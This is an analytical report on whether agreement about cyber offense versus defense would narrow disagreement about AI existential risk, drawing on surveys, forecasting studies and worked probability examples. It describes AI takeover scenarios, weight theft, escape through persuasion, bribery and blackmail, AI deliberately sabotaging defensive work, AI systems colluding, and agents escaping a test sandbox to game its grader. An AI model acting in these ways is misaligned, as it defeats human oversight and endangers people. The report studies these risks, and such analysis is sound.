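# What would still divide AI optimists and pessimists if the cyber offense-defense balance were settled

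## The question and the estimates it compares

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some put the chance at a small fraction of 1%, others above 50%. They also disagree about many narrower questions that affect these estimates, including whether AI will do more to help people break into computers or to keep intruders out. Power, water and banking all depend on computers, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control would need computers to run on. Agreement about computer security might therefore bring the estimates of catastrophe closer together. The question is how much closer, and what would still keep them apart.

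In this report, an optimist is someone whose estimate is around 1% or less, and a pessimist is someone whose estimate is around 10% or more, whatever their temperament. The gap is the difference between their estimates. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate.

### Attack and defense in computer security

The cyber offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack computer systems successfully compared with defending them, at a given level of effort on both sides. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in international relations in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. On land, an old rule of thumb favors the defender: an invader needs about three times as many soldiers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus on which side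 has the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe attackers do. He collected nine arguments for each side and considered how each would fare as AI improved. The arguments include that attackers need only one success and choose whom to strike and when, and that defenders lay out their own networks, can watch them and can slow an intruder down.

AI strengthens some arguments on both lists. It could take over monitoring and repair work that overwhelms human defenders today, but it could also find new vulnerabilities faster than anyone can fix them. In its summary of the work, CSET judges that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does the defensive work reliably and defenders keep pace with new discoveries, an outcome it calls "far from guaranteed". Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. The question is hard partly because "balance" can refer to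 money spent, damage done, influence over a rival or inconvenience, and these measures may favor different sides. For example, intrusions might be cheap and constant but do only small, reversible harm.

### What the thought experiment fixes

Settling the balance means assuming that optimists and pessimists accept the same answer about cyber outcomes. Any such answer is artificial, given Lohn's findings. Damage is the outcome that matters most here because the concern is catastrophe, and the assumption about damage has two versions.

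In the first case, defenders win when both sides put in similar effort. Attacks on important computer systems mostly fail, or the victims contain them and recover, including when the attacker is an AI system. In the second case, anyone who makes a serious attempt on a power grid, a bank or an AI company's servers usually gets in and can do lasting harm.

Both versions leave open everything else that AI can do. They don't settle whether developers can achieve alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals they intend, including in situations it was not trained on. They also don't settle the size of biological uplift, the added ability AI gives someone to make and use a biological weapon, or takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They also leave open whether companies and governments would respond in time.

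In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test graded them and to trick it. If defenders win, an attack like that fails, but this would not change why the agents launched it or what similar agents might do by means other than hacking. It also would not protect against misuse of access that people give AI willingly. For example, an AI system that already runs a bank's payments does not need to break into the bank. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, argues in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that people give AI more power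 with each part of the economy they automate.

### Conditional estimates

A conditional estimate is the probability someone gives to catastrophe assuming something else is true. In an invented example, Ann, a pessimist, gives catastrophe a 25% chance if attackers win and 15% if defenders win. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 20%. Ben, an optimist, also thinks they are equally likely, but his estimates are 1.2% and 0.8%, or 1% overall. The gap between Ann and Ben is 19 percentage points. It would narrow to 14.2 points if the balance were settled for defenders and widen to 23.8 if it were settled for attackers, so most of their disagreement is about something other than who wins.

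The same overall estimates could also come from a different disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both gave catastrophe a 40% chance if attackers win and no chance if defenders do, but Ann gave attackers a 50% chance of winning and Ben gave them 2.5%. Their overall estimates would again be 20% and 1%, but settling the cyber question either way would now close the gap completely. Because the overall estimates are the same in both cases, telling the cases apart requires the conditional estimates.

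The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Ann's 20% is 19 points above Ben's 1%, and twenty times as large. If Ben dropped to 0.1%, the difference would grow only to 19.9 points, but Ann's estimate would be two hundred times his. Because optimists' estimates are so small, the gap in points mostly reflects what pessimists believe, while the ratio is equally sensitive to both groups' estimates.

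Forecasters make conditional estimates like this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

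### Assuming an answer and learning it

"If attackers win" can mean supposing that they win while keeping every other belief about AI fixed, or imagining that we learn from the news that they have won. The news would also be evidence about AI more broadly, because systems that can defeat every defense are probably good at other things too, such as biology or misleading the people who oversee them.

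Ann's example shows how much this can matter. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to become very capable or only moderately capable, and gives attackers an 80% chance of winning if it is very capable and a 20% chance if it is not. If attackers win, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% with very capable AI and 10% with moderately capable AI. If she merely assumes that attackers win, she keeps the two levels of capability equally likely, and her estimate of catastrophe is the midpoint, 25%. If she instead learns that they have won, she raises the chance of very capable AI from 50% to 80%, and her estimate becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. The extra nine points come entirely from what she has learned about AI in general.

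In symbols, let X be catastrophe, C the cyber outcome and K the level of AI capability, and add up over the possible values of K:

- assuming C: the sum of P(X | C, K) × P(K)
- learning C: the sum of P(X | C, K) × P(K | C)

Only the last factor differs. If attackers win, that factor raises Ann's estimate. A defenders' victory would be harder to interpret. Defenders might win because very capable AI systems had repaired the world's software, or because AI had stalled and attackers never got much out of it. The first explanation should make Ann more worried about biological weapons, and the second less worried.

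The thought experiment asks us to assume a cyber outcome without treating it as evidence about anything else. Ordinary conditional probability does treat the outcome as evidence, so a forecaster answering an "if" question will usually account for what it would reveal about other things, unless the question rules that out. Real conditional forecasts may therefore show a larger effect of the cyber outcome than hacking alone would produce, which is a reason to read them with some care.

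### The spread of estimates in late 2026

The broadest recent sample comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading research venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the survey in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

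In the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The writer Richard Hanania reports the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. By the labels above, about half of these researchers are pessimists and roughly a quarter are optimists.

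Quartiles also leave out the most extreme answers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10% with far less spread, probably partly because the models were repeating published polls like this one. AI Impacts thinks the human survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and the answers predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

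Some of those company researchers have since given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, posted his in September 2026, after his former colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. He offered it as a personal view and later added that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate alongside those of two other researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. At the other end of the range, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes published estimates from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Marc Andreessen, a technology investor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 experts using a much looser definition of catastrophe,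 which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains.

| Whose estimate | What counts | By when | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | No date given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
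| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Death of all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date given | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | IDM |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", not defined further | No date given | Under 0.01% | Grey and Segerie |
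| Marc Andreessen | "Doom", not defined further | No date given | 0% | Grey and Segerie |

Hubinger's estimate is more than a thousand times LeCun's, but the people in the table are not a representative sample. Irving and Nanda, for example, gave their estimates in a series of interviews. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety staff are over-represented.

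### What counts as catastrophe, and by when

Several of these estimates are around 10%, but they cover different outcomes. The surveyed researchers had no deadline and could count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over it. Hubinger counted only the death of everyone within ten years. Any outcome that fits his description also fits the survey's, so his answer to the survey question could not be lower than his published figure and might be much higher. The 272 experts considered a far less severe outcome. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300, and the world could recover from such a loss. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether recovery is possible, and a catastrophic risk in their sense may strike a tenth of the world's population. They count a permanent totalitarian regime as existential, which many people who talk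 about extinction would leave out.

News coverage blurs these differences. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although people might survive a loss of control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does mean extinction, which he describes in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* as "the last human drawing the last breath".

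The time horizon can change an estimate just as much. At a steady rate from 2026 onward, a 10% risk per decade adds up to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% risk by 2100 works out to only about 1.4% per decade. Hardly anyone expects a steady rate, though, so the correct conversion depends on when a person thinks the danger will arrive. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which is outside Hubinger's ten years. Someone who shares that date could look like an optimist about the next decade and a pessimist about the century. Time horizons can also be misreported, as when the L.A. Times' summary of its own article changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

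Some estimates carry conditions that people omit when they repeat them. Williams gave his 70% for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so it can't be compared with LeCun's figure without adjustment. Conversely, one commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, though he also called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

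The most useful numbers for measuring a gap come from people who answered the same question with the same deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked optimists and pessimists such a question, and the group estimates were 0.12% for the optimists and 20% for the pessimists.

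## How each side argues when the cyber answer goes against it

Ann, the hypothetical pessimist, still gives catastrophe a 15% chance if defenders win, and Ben, the hypothetical optimist, still gives it only 1.2% if attackers win. Many real people reason like them, and each side has to explain why its estimate changes so little when the cyber answer seems to count against it.

The best-known pessimist case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody chooses the systems' goals. They expect that a system far more capable than people would pursue its goals, take the resources it needed and win any conflict over those resources. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present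 an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed society only as fast as people and organizations adopted them, and they distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has over the world.

### What hacking does in stories of catastrophe

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines Yudkowsky and Soares's story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable gets around its safeguards and secretly steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it makes itself far more capable and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

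Stealing the weights is the clearest case of hacking in the story. An AI that can break out of its developer's network can run where nobody knows to switch it off. If defenders win, it stays on machines the developer controls, but the developer may run a great many copies of it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that training a system costs far more than running it, so a company that has just trained an AI with roughly human abilities could afford to run a huge number of copies. Together these copies, all made deliberately by the company, might outnumber people and command more resources, even if no single copy was smarter than a person.

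A criminal group or a foreign government can also steal a model's weights and run the model without the developer's rules. Secure servers would prevent the theft, but they make no difference when a developer publishes the weights.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports the book's argument that an AI might pay people to act for it, blackmail them with stolen secrets, or gain leverage by hacking the systems that run critical infrastructure. Secure computers would prevent the infrastructure hacks and most of the theft of secrets, but they wouldn't stop people from giving an AI money. One language model posted a request on X for money to rent a server, and it now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its followers' donations.

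*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a wider set of stories about how AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people. Andrew Critch works on AI safety at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced his move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). They classify the stories by who, if anyone, meant to kill, with one story each for nobody, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, and an AI. The table sorts the stories by how much they depend on hacking.

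| Who intends to kill | What happens | Part played by hacking | If defenders win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, dominate work and elections, and turn farmland over to machines; people starve | None | Unchanged |
| States | Drone fleets retaliate under preset rules, and small border violations grow into a world war | None | Unchanged |
| An institution | A robotics company fights its government, other companies join in, and one releases a disease while keeping the vaccine as a bargaining chip | A covert cyberattack on the government brings a military response | Probably much the same |
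| Individuals | Groups that want everyone dead rehearse in simulations, then attack worldwide | Not specified | Depends on their methods |
| An AI | A social media AI obtains a more capable system through a bribed employee, and the two seize the internet and many robots | Central once the bribe has worked | Fails as written |

In the institution's story, the government traces the cyberattack and sends in troops. It could also trace a failed attack, and by then the company has enraged the government with an unauthorized strike on a foreign country. The AI's story depends much more on hacking, but the first breach still comes from a robot carrying a bag of cash to an impressionable employee. By that point, people have let AI systems run companies and make almost every important decision. If the AI never seized the internet, AI systems would still control most of the economy, with their owners'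 consent.

Two of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories involve no hacking, but they offer the stories as possibilities and attach no probabilities to them, so the count doesn't mean that 40% of the risk is free of hacking. Secure computers would considerably reassure someone who worries almost entirely about a deliberate AI takeover, but would do nothing to reassure someone who expects people to starve in a machine economy.

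### Routes that need no break-in

The simplest way for an AI to get access without breaking in is to be given it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that skeptics used to assume any sensible developer would isolate an advanced AI. Companies have instead connected their systems to the internet, let them run code and offered them access to people's email, because a system with access is worth more money.

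They add that isolating the AI would not work anyway. Suppose an AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and her company hopes to get new technology from it. Alice will have to build things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then affect the world through her. An AI that can't affect the world is safe, but nobody would pay for it. The argument shows that a useful AI needs some way to affect the world, but not how much harm it could do that way. Alice could limit her requests to things that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, but she would give up the inventions that are hardest to verify, which may be the ones her company most wants.

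Persuasion is a second route. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, also from the supplement, lists paying, tricking, blackmailing and asking people. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that was prone to flattery, users demanded it back in numbers that surprised the company's researchers, although the model had not tried to recruit them. Another language model drew hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade. Both cases show that AI can move crowds, but turning up to a parade takes little effort, and nobody in either case had to break the law or put anyone in danger.

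Organizations can also make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI has a 10% chance of winning over each of three guards, and the guards decide independently, it has a 0.1% chance of winning over all three. But their decisions may not be independent, since an argument that works on one guard may well work on the others. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on work at the think tank RAND, calls the approval requirement the stronger part of RAND's proposal but doubts that the chance of failure can be as small as RAND suggests.

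An AI would also need people's cooperation at first to use robots or biology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some companies to put AI in charge of robot fleets voluntarily, and they think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That last claim depends on how hard it is to kill everyone with a disease, which is a separate dispute.

The gradual handover of the economy to AI is the route least affected by computer security, because it involves no crime or deception and each step is profitable for whoever takes it. Secure computers might even speed it up, since a hospital or government that no longer fears intruders has one less reason to keep people in charge.

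### Whether a blocked AI would find another way

The list of routes rests on a more general argument. We can be sure that a strong chess engine will beat any human player, even if we can't predict its moves. As AI Frontiers explains, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can likewise be sure a superintelligent AI would win a conflict with humans without knowing how it would win. On this view, closing off hacking would only change the AI's method.

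Chess is a favorable example, though, because both players start with the same pieces. An engine that starts without its queen and rooks will lose to a good player, however well it calculates. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligent AI would still be constrained by computation, information theory and physics. Kraus observes that Sable overcomes one obstacle after another, and that people could make many of them harder to get past. AI companies could guard their weights better, for instance, and laboratories could check who is using their equipment.

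Blocking one route to catastrophe reduces the risk more when the other routes depend on it. Suppose a hostile AI has five independent ways to cause a catastrophe, one of them hacking, and each has a 50% chance of working. Removing hacking lowers the chance that at least one works only from 97% to 94%. If each has a 5% chance, removing hacking lowers the total from about 23% to 19%. But if every plan requires hacking, removing it lowers the chance to zero.

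Sable's story falls in between. It is a sequence of steps, but most of the hacking steps have substitutes. A company might deploy the copies that Sable would otherwise have to steal, and a paid helper might open the laboratory. But the substitutes all depend on people, who can refuse, make mistakes or call the police. A failed attempt may also expose the AI before it can try the other four routes. Secure computers would therefore make a takeover slower and more visible even if they did not prevent it, though how much that helps depends on whether anyone acts on what they see.

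### The optimist when attackers win

In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls how often officials and journalists have predicted catastrophe from cyberattacks, including a US defense secretary's warning of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". None of these catastrophes has happened. Within six weeks in 2017, North Korea's WannaCry virus and Russia's NotPetya operation disrupted critical services around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage. Ten billion dollars was about one eight-thousandth of the roughly $80 trillion the world economy produced that year. Most developed countries record no deaths from cyberattacks in their official statistics.

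Martin gives three reasons. First, people have mostly not left human safety entirely to computers. Second, the most destructive tools have belonged to a few states, which think carefully before using them. Third, defenders can use the same technology as attackers. If we assume attackers win, the third reason no longer holds. Martin thinks the second is already weakening, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and terrorist groups that want such tools would be less cautious than states. The optimist then has to rely mainly on the first reason.

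Physical design and trained staff can limit the harm when networks fail, and they would still work in a world where attackers usually get in. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines canceled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, using backup communications and manual flying. When railway signals fail, trains should stop. Martin's main exception is healthcare, where a network failure can delay operations that people need to survive. The quiet of past decades is weaker evidence that the harm would stay limited. Martin himself says that offense has never had comprehensive superiority over defense, so that record comes from a world unlike the one the thought experiment assumes.

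The optimist concedes that attackers who can enter any network could black out cities and empty bank accounts, and that a long failure of power and water would kill people. But to cause an existential catastrophe, the optimist argues, they would have to reach nearly everyone and also prevent recovery. Engineers can rebuild a grid, banks can restore records from offline copies, and many people grow food with little help from computers. The optimist also argues that if anyone who makes a serious attempt can break into a server, governments can break into the servers running a rogue AI.

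Pessimists can reply that an AI would not need to kill everyone. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an AI that kills 1% of the world's population, about 83 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. This would count as an existential catastrophe under any definition that includes permanent loss of control. Optimists then have to argue that people would resist or that the AI could not hold on to power, and neither point has much to do with computer security.

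The optimist's estimate in this case also depends heavily on automation spreading slowly, and people could choose to speed it up. Martin finds it encouraging that societies have been slow to let cars drive themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of caution to continue wherever safety is at stake. But if companies remove manual backups and put AI in charge of transport, hospitals and weapons, a break-in could kill far more people than it can today.

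### Buterin's case that defense changes the outcome

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the pessimist's claim that an AI blocked on one route would succeed by another. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity in 2030 with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin accepts rapid AI progress for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029.

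He argues that people with medicine that good would also have better protection against disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate testing by three and stronger immunity by one and a half. Together, these would cut it eighteenfold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Such defenses would work only if local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and it does not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

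Buterin considers the condition about hacking achievable. In his view, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would have the advantage at first. Once such tools are widely available, software developers can run them before releasing code, and attackers will find little left to exploit. He expects bugs to persist where people's intentions are hard to specify and in software that nobody needs to secure, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AI workers could not produce secure code, superintelligence would be much less powerful than pessimists suppose.

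His argument does not require defenders to win outright. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would even partly fail might deter it. This answers the argument from many routes, which depends on the assumption that an AI loses nothing by trying.

If the cyber balance were settled in the defenders' favor, Buterin's condition about hacking would be met, but his other two would remain open, and much of the criticism concerns those. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answers Buterin's essay passage by passage. He concedes that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time to build defenses. But he expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors, leaving no trustworthy second AI to build those defenses. He argues that protecting France's power grid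 and network from hackers would not save the country if it then had to fight an army of robots from American and Chinese factories.

In the replies, Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would develop the defensive technology and could do the work badly on purpose. Tom Davidson thought people might catch them. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own fifty, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that a company that already trusted its AI would agree on what a missing idea meant.

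They also disagreed about what several untrustworthy AI systems would do. Lukas Finnveden expected them to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by informing on the rest, because people can back their promises with laws and courts. Finnveden agreed that people should offer such deals but doubted that they would offer enough. Yudkowsky, who had not read the essay, questioned whether defenses arrive in time. He noted that chatbots had already drawn some users into psychosis and that nobody had built an AI to talk them out of it.

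Buterin shows that the outcome depends on more than the abilities of the leading AI, and Kokotajlo concedes much of this. They still dispute whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI, how far ahead the leader would be, and whether companies would build defenses before they needed them. Those questions are about alignment, takeoff speed and institutions, so the two could agree completely about computer security and still disagree on all three.

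### How the cyber answer changes the other disagreements

The cyber outcome also affects those questions directly. The thought experiment should count these effects, because they result from whether offense or defense wins, but not the evidence about AI's general abilities that Ann would get from hearing the news.

Biological uplift is the most obvious case. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how people use them, but anyone who has the weights can undo the training and avoid the monitoring. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes this point about openly published models, and it also applies to stolen ones. If attackers win, any capable model could be stolen and stripped of its biological safeguards, and even if defenders win, the safeguards last only until someone openly publishes a model of similar ability.

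Theft also helps rivals catch up, which could raise or lower the risk. Kokotajlo thinks the work needed to make an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. A company that expects a competitor to steal its latest model may feel it can't take that time. But theft also makes it harder for one company or country to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it, which is what Buterin fears most.

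The size of this effect depends on takeoff speed. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the runner-up stays fixed. If abilities double every six months, a leader who is six months ahead is always twice as good. If growth keeps accelerating, a six-month lead becomes a larger and larger advantage, and a stolen model is worth more to whoever is behind.

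Regulators need computers they can trust. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips, and inspectors would learn little if the operators could falsify the readings. Buterin notes that many of the technologies that would secure hardware against attack would also help to verify a treaty. Oversight within companies needs secure computers too. Kraus suggests using cheap AI models to review a more capable system's memory, output and email for signs of malice, which works only if that system can't tamper with the reviewers. Officials would also be easier to blackmail if attackers had the advantage.

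Strong cyber defenses would also have drawbacks. Some strategists hope that the United States and China will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligent AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Easy and reliable hacking would make the threat more credible, so strong defenses would remove one possible restraint on a race. Strong defenses would also protect the data centers of a company or an AI that had already seized power.

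## What forecasters said when asked about cyberattacks directly

If the arguments on both sides are right, settling the cyber balance would leave most of the gap in place. Data from the Forecasting Research Institute help to check this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people with low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe and 11 with high ones, and asked how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030, including a run of harmful, AI-assisted cyberattacks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the two groups "skeptics" and "concerned" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

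Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, generalists whose short-term forecasts had proved accurate. The other two were experts in a relevant field. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely.

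The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarize the other's view. By the end, each group could give a fair account of the other's best arguments, but their estimates had barely changed. The concerned group started with a median of 25% and finished at 20%, while the skeptics started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

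The forecasters estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which an AI controlled billions of living people would not count. But this strict definition explains only a little of the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

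### The answers on cyberattacks

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, and the organizers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions and about ten minutes on each of the rest, including the one about cyberattacks. The answer to that question would be yes only if two things both happened before 2030: at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks relied on AI, and an outside breach of computer security killed or injured at least a hundred people.

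The median concerned participant gave the cyberattacks a 20% chance of happening, and the median skeptic gave them 10%. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 21% whether or not the attacks happen. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if they happen and 0.10% if they don't. The gap between the groups is therefore about 20.9 percentage points in both cases. The concerned group's estimate is 175 times the skeptics' if the attacks happen and 210 times if they don't.

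A median can stay the same while individual forecasts move in opposite directions. To see whether that happened here, we need measures for each forecaster and each pair of forecasters.

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects their estimate to change when they learn the answer to a question. A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind has low VOI if they are almost sure the event won't happen.

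Let U be existential catastrophe and C the event in the question. The calculation starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

- KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose forecasters receive a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. If p is correct, KL(p, q) is the improvement in score that someone should expect from switching from q to p. VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

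- VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would put catastrophe at 28% if that happened and 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the divergences of these two estimates from 20% are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would give her the maximum VOI, 0.217, so the question about AI avoiding shutdown provides about 2% of the maximum.

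Comparing each question with the maximum is fairer to skeptics, who are already nearly certain and have little left to learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

The skeptics' median value of information (VOI) for the cyberattack question was zero. VOI can't be negative, so at least half of the skeptics who answered expected to learn nothing from it. The concerned group's median was 0.0000034. That group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Its median VOI was almost 1,900 times that of the cyberattack question.

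### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink on learning the answer to a question. If their estimates are a and b, the measure of their disagreement is:

- D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

For an event that either happens or doesn't, this simplifies to the difference between a and b multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). It therefore reflects both the gap in percentage points and, approximately, the gap as a ratio. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement later:

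- VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D if C + P\*(not C) × D if not C]

P\*(C) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. They expect to disagree less if the VOD is positive and more if it is negative.

The study's worked example is the question of whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table gives estimates of the probability of catastrophe from a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. The last column is calculated from the formula.

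| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the compromise between them is 22.2%. Their expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, roughly 5% of their present disagreement. The gap shrinks by about one point, to 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently by applying the 5.35% reduction in D to the 22.7-point gap.

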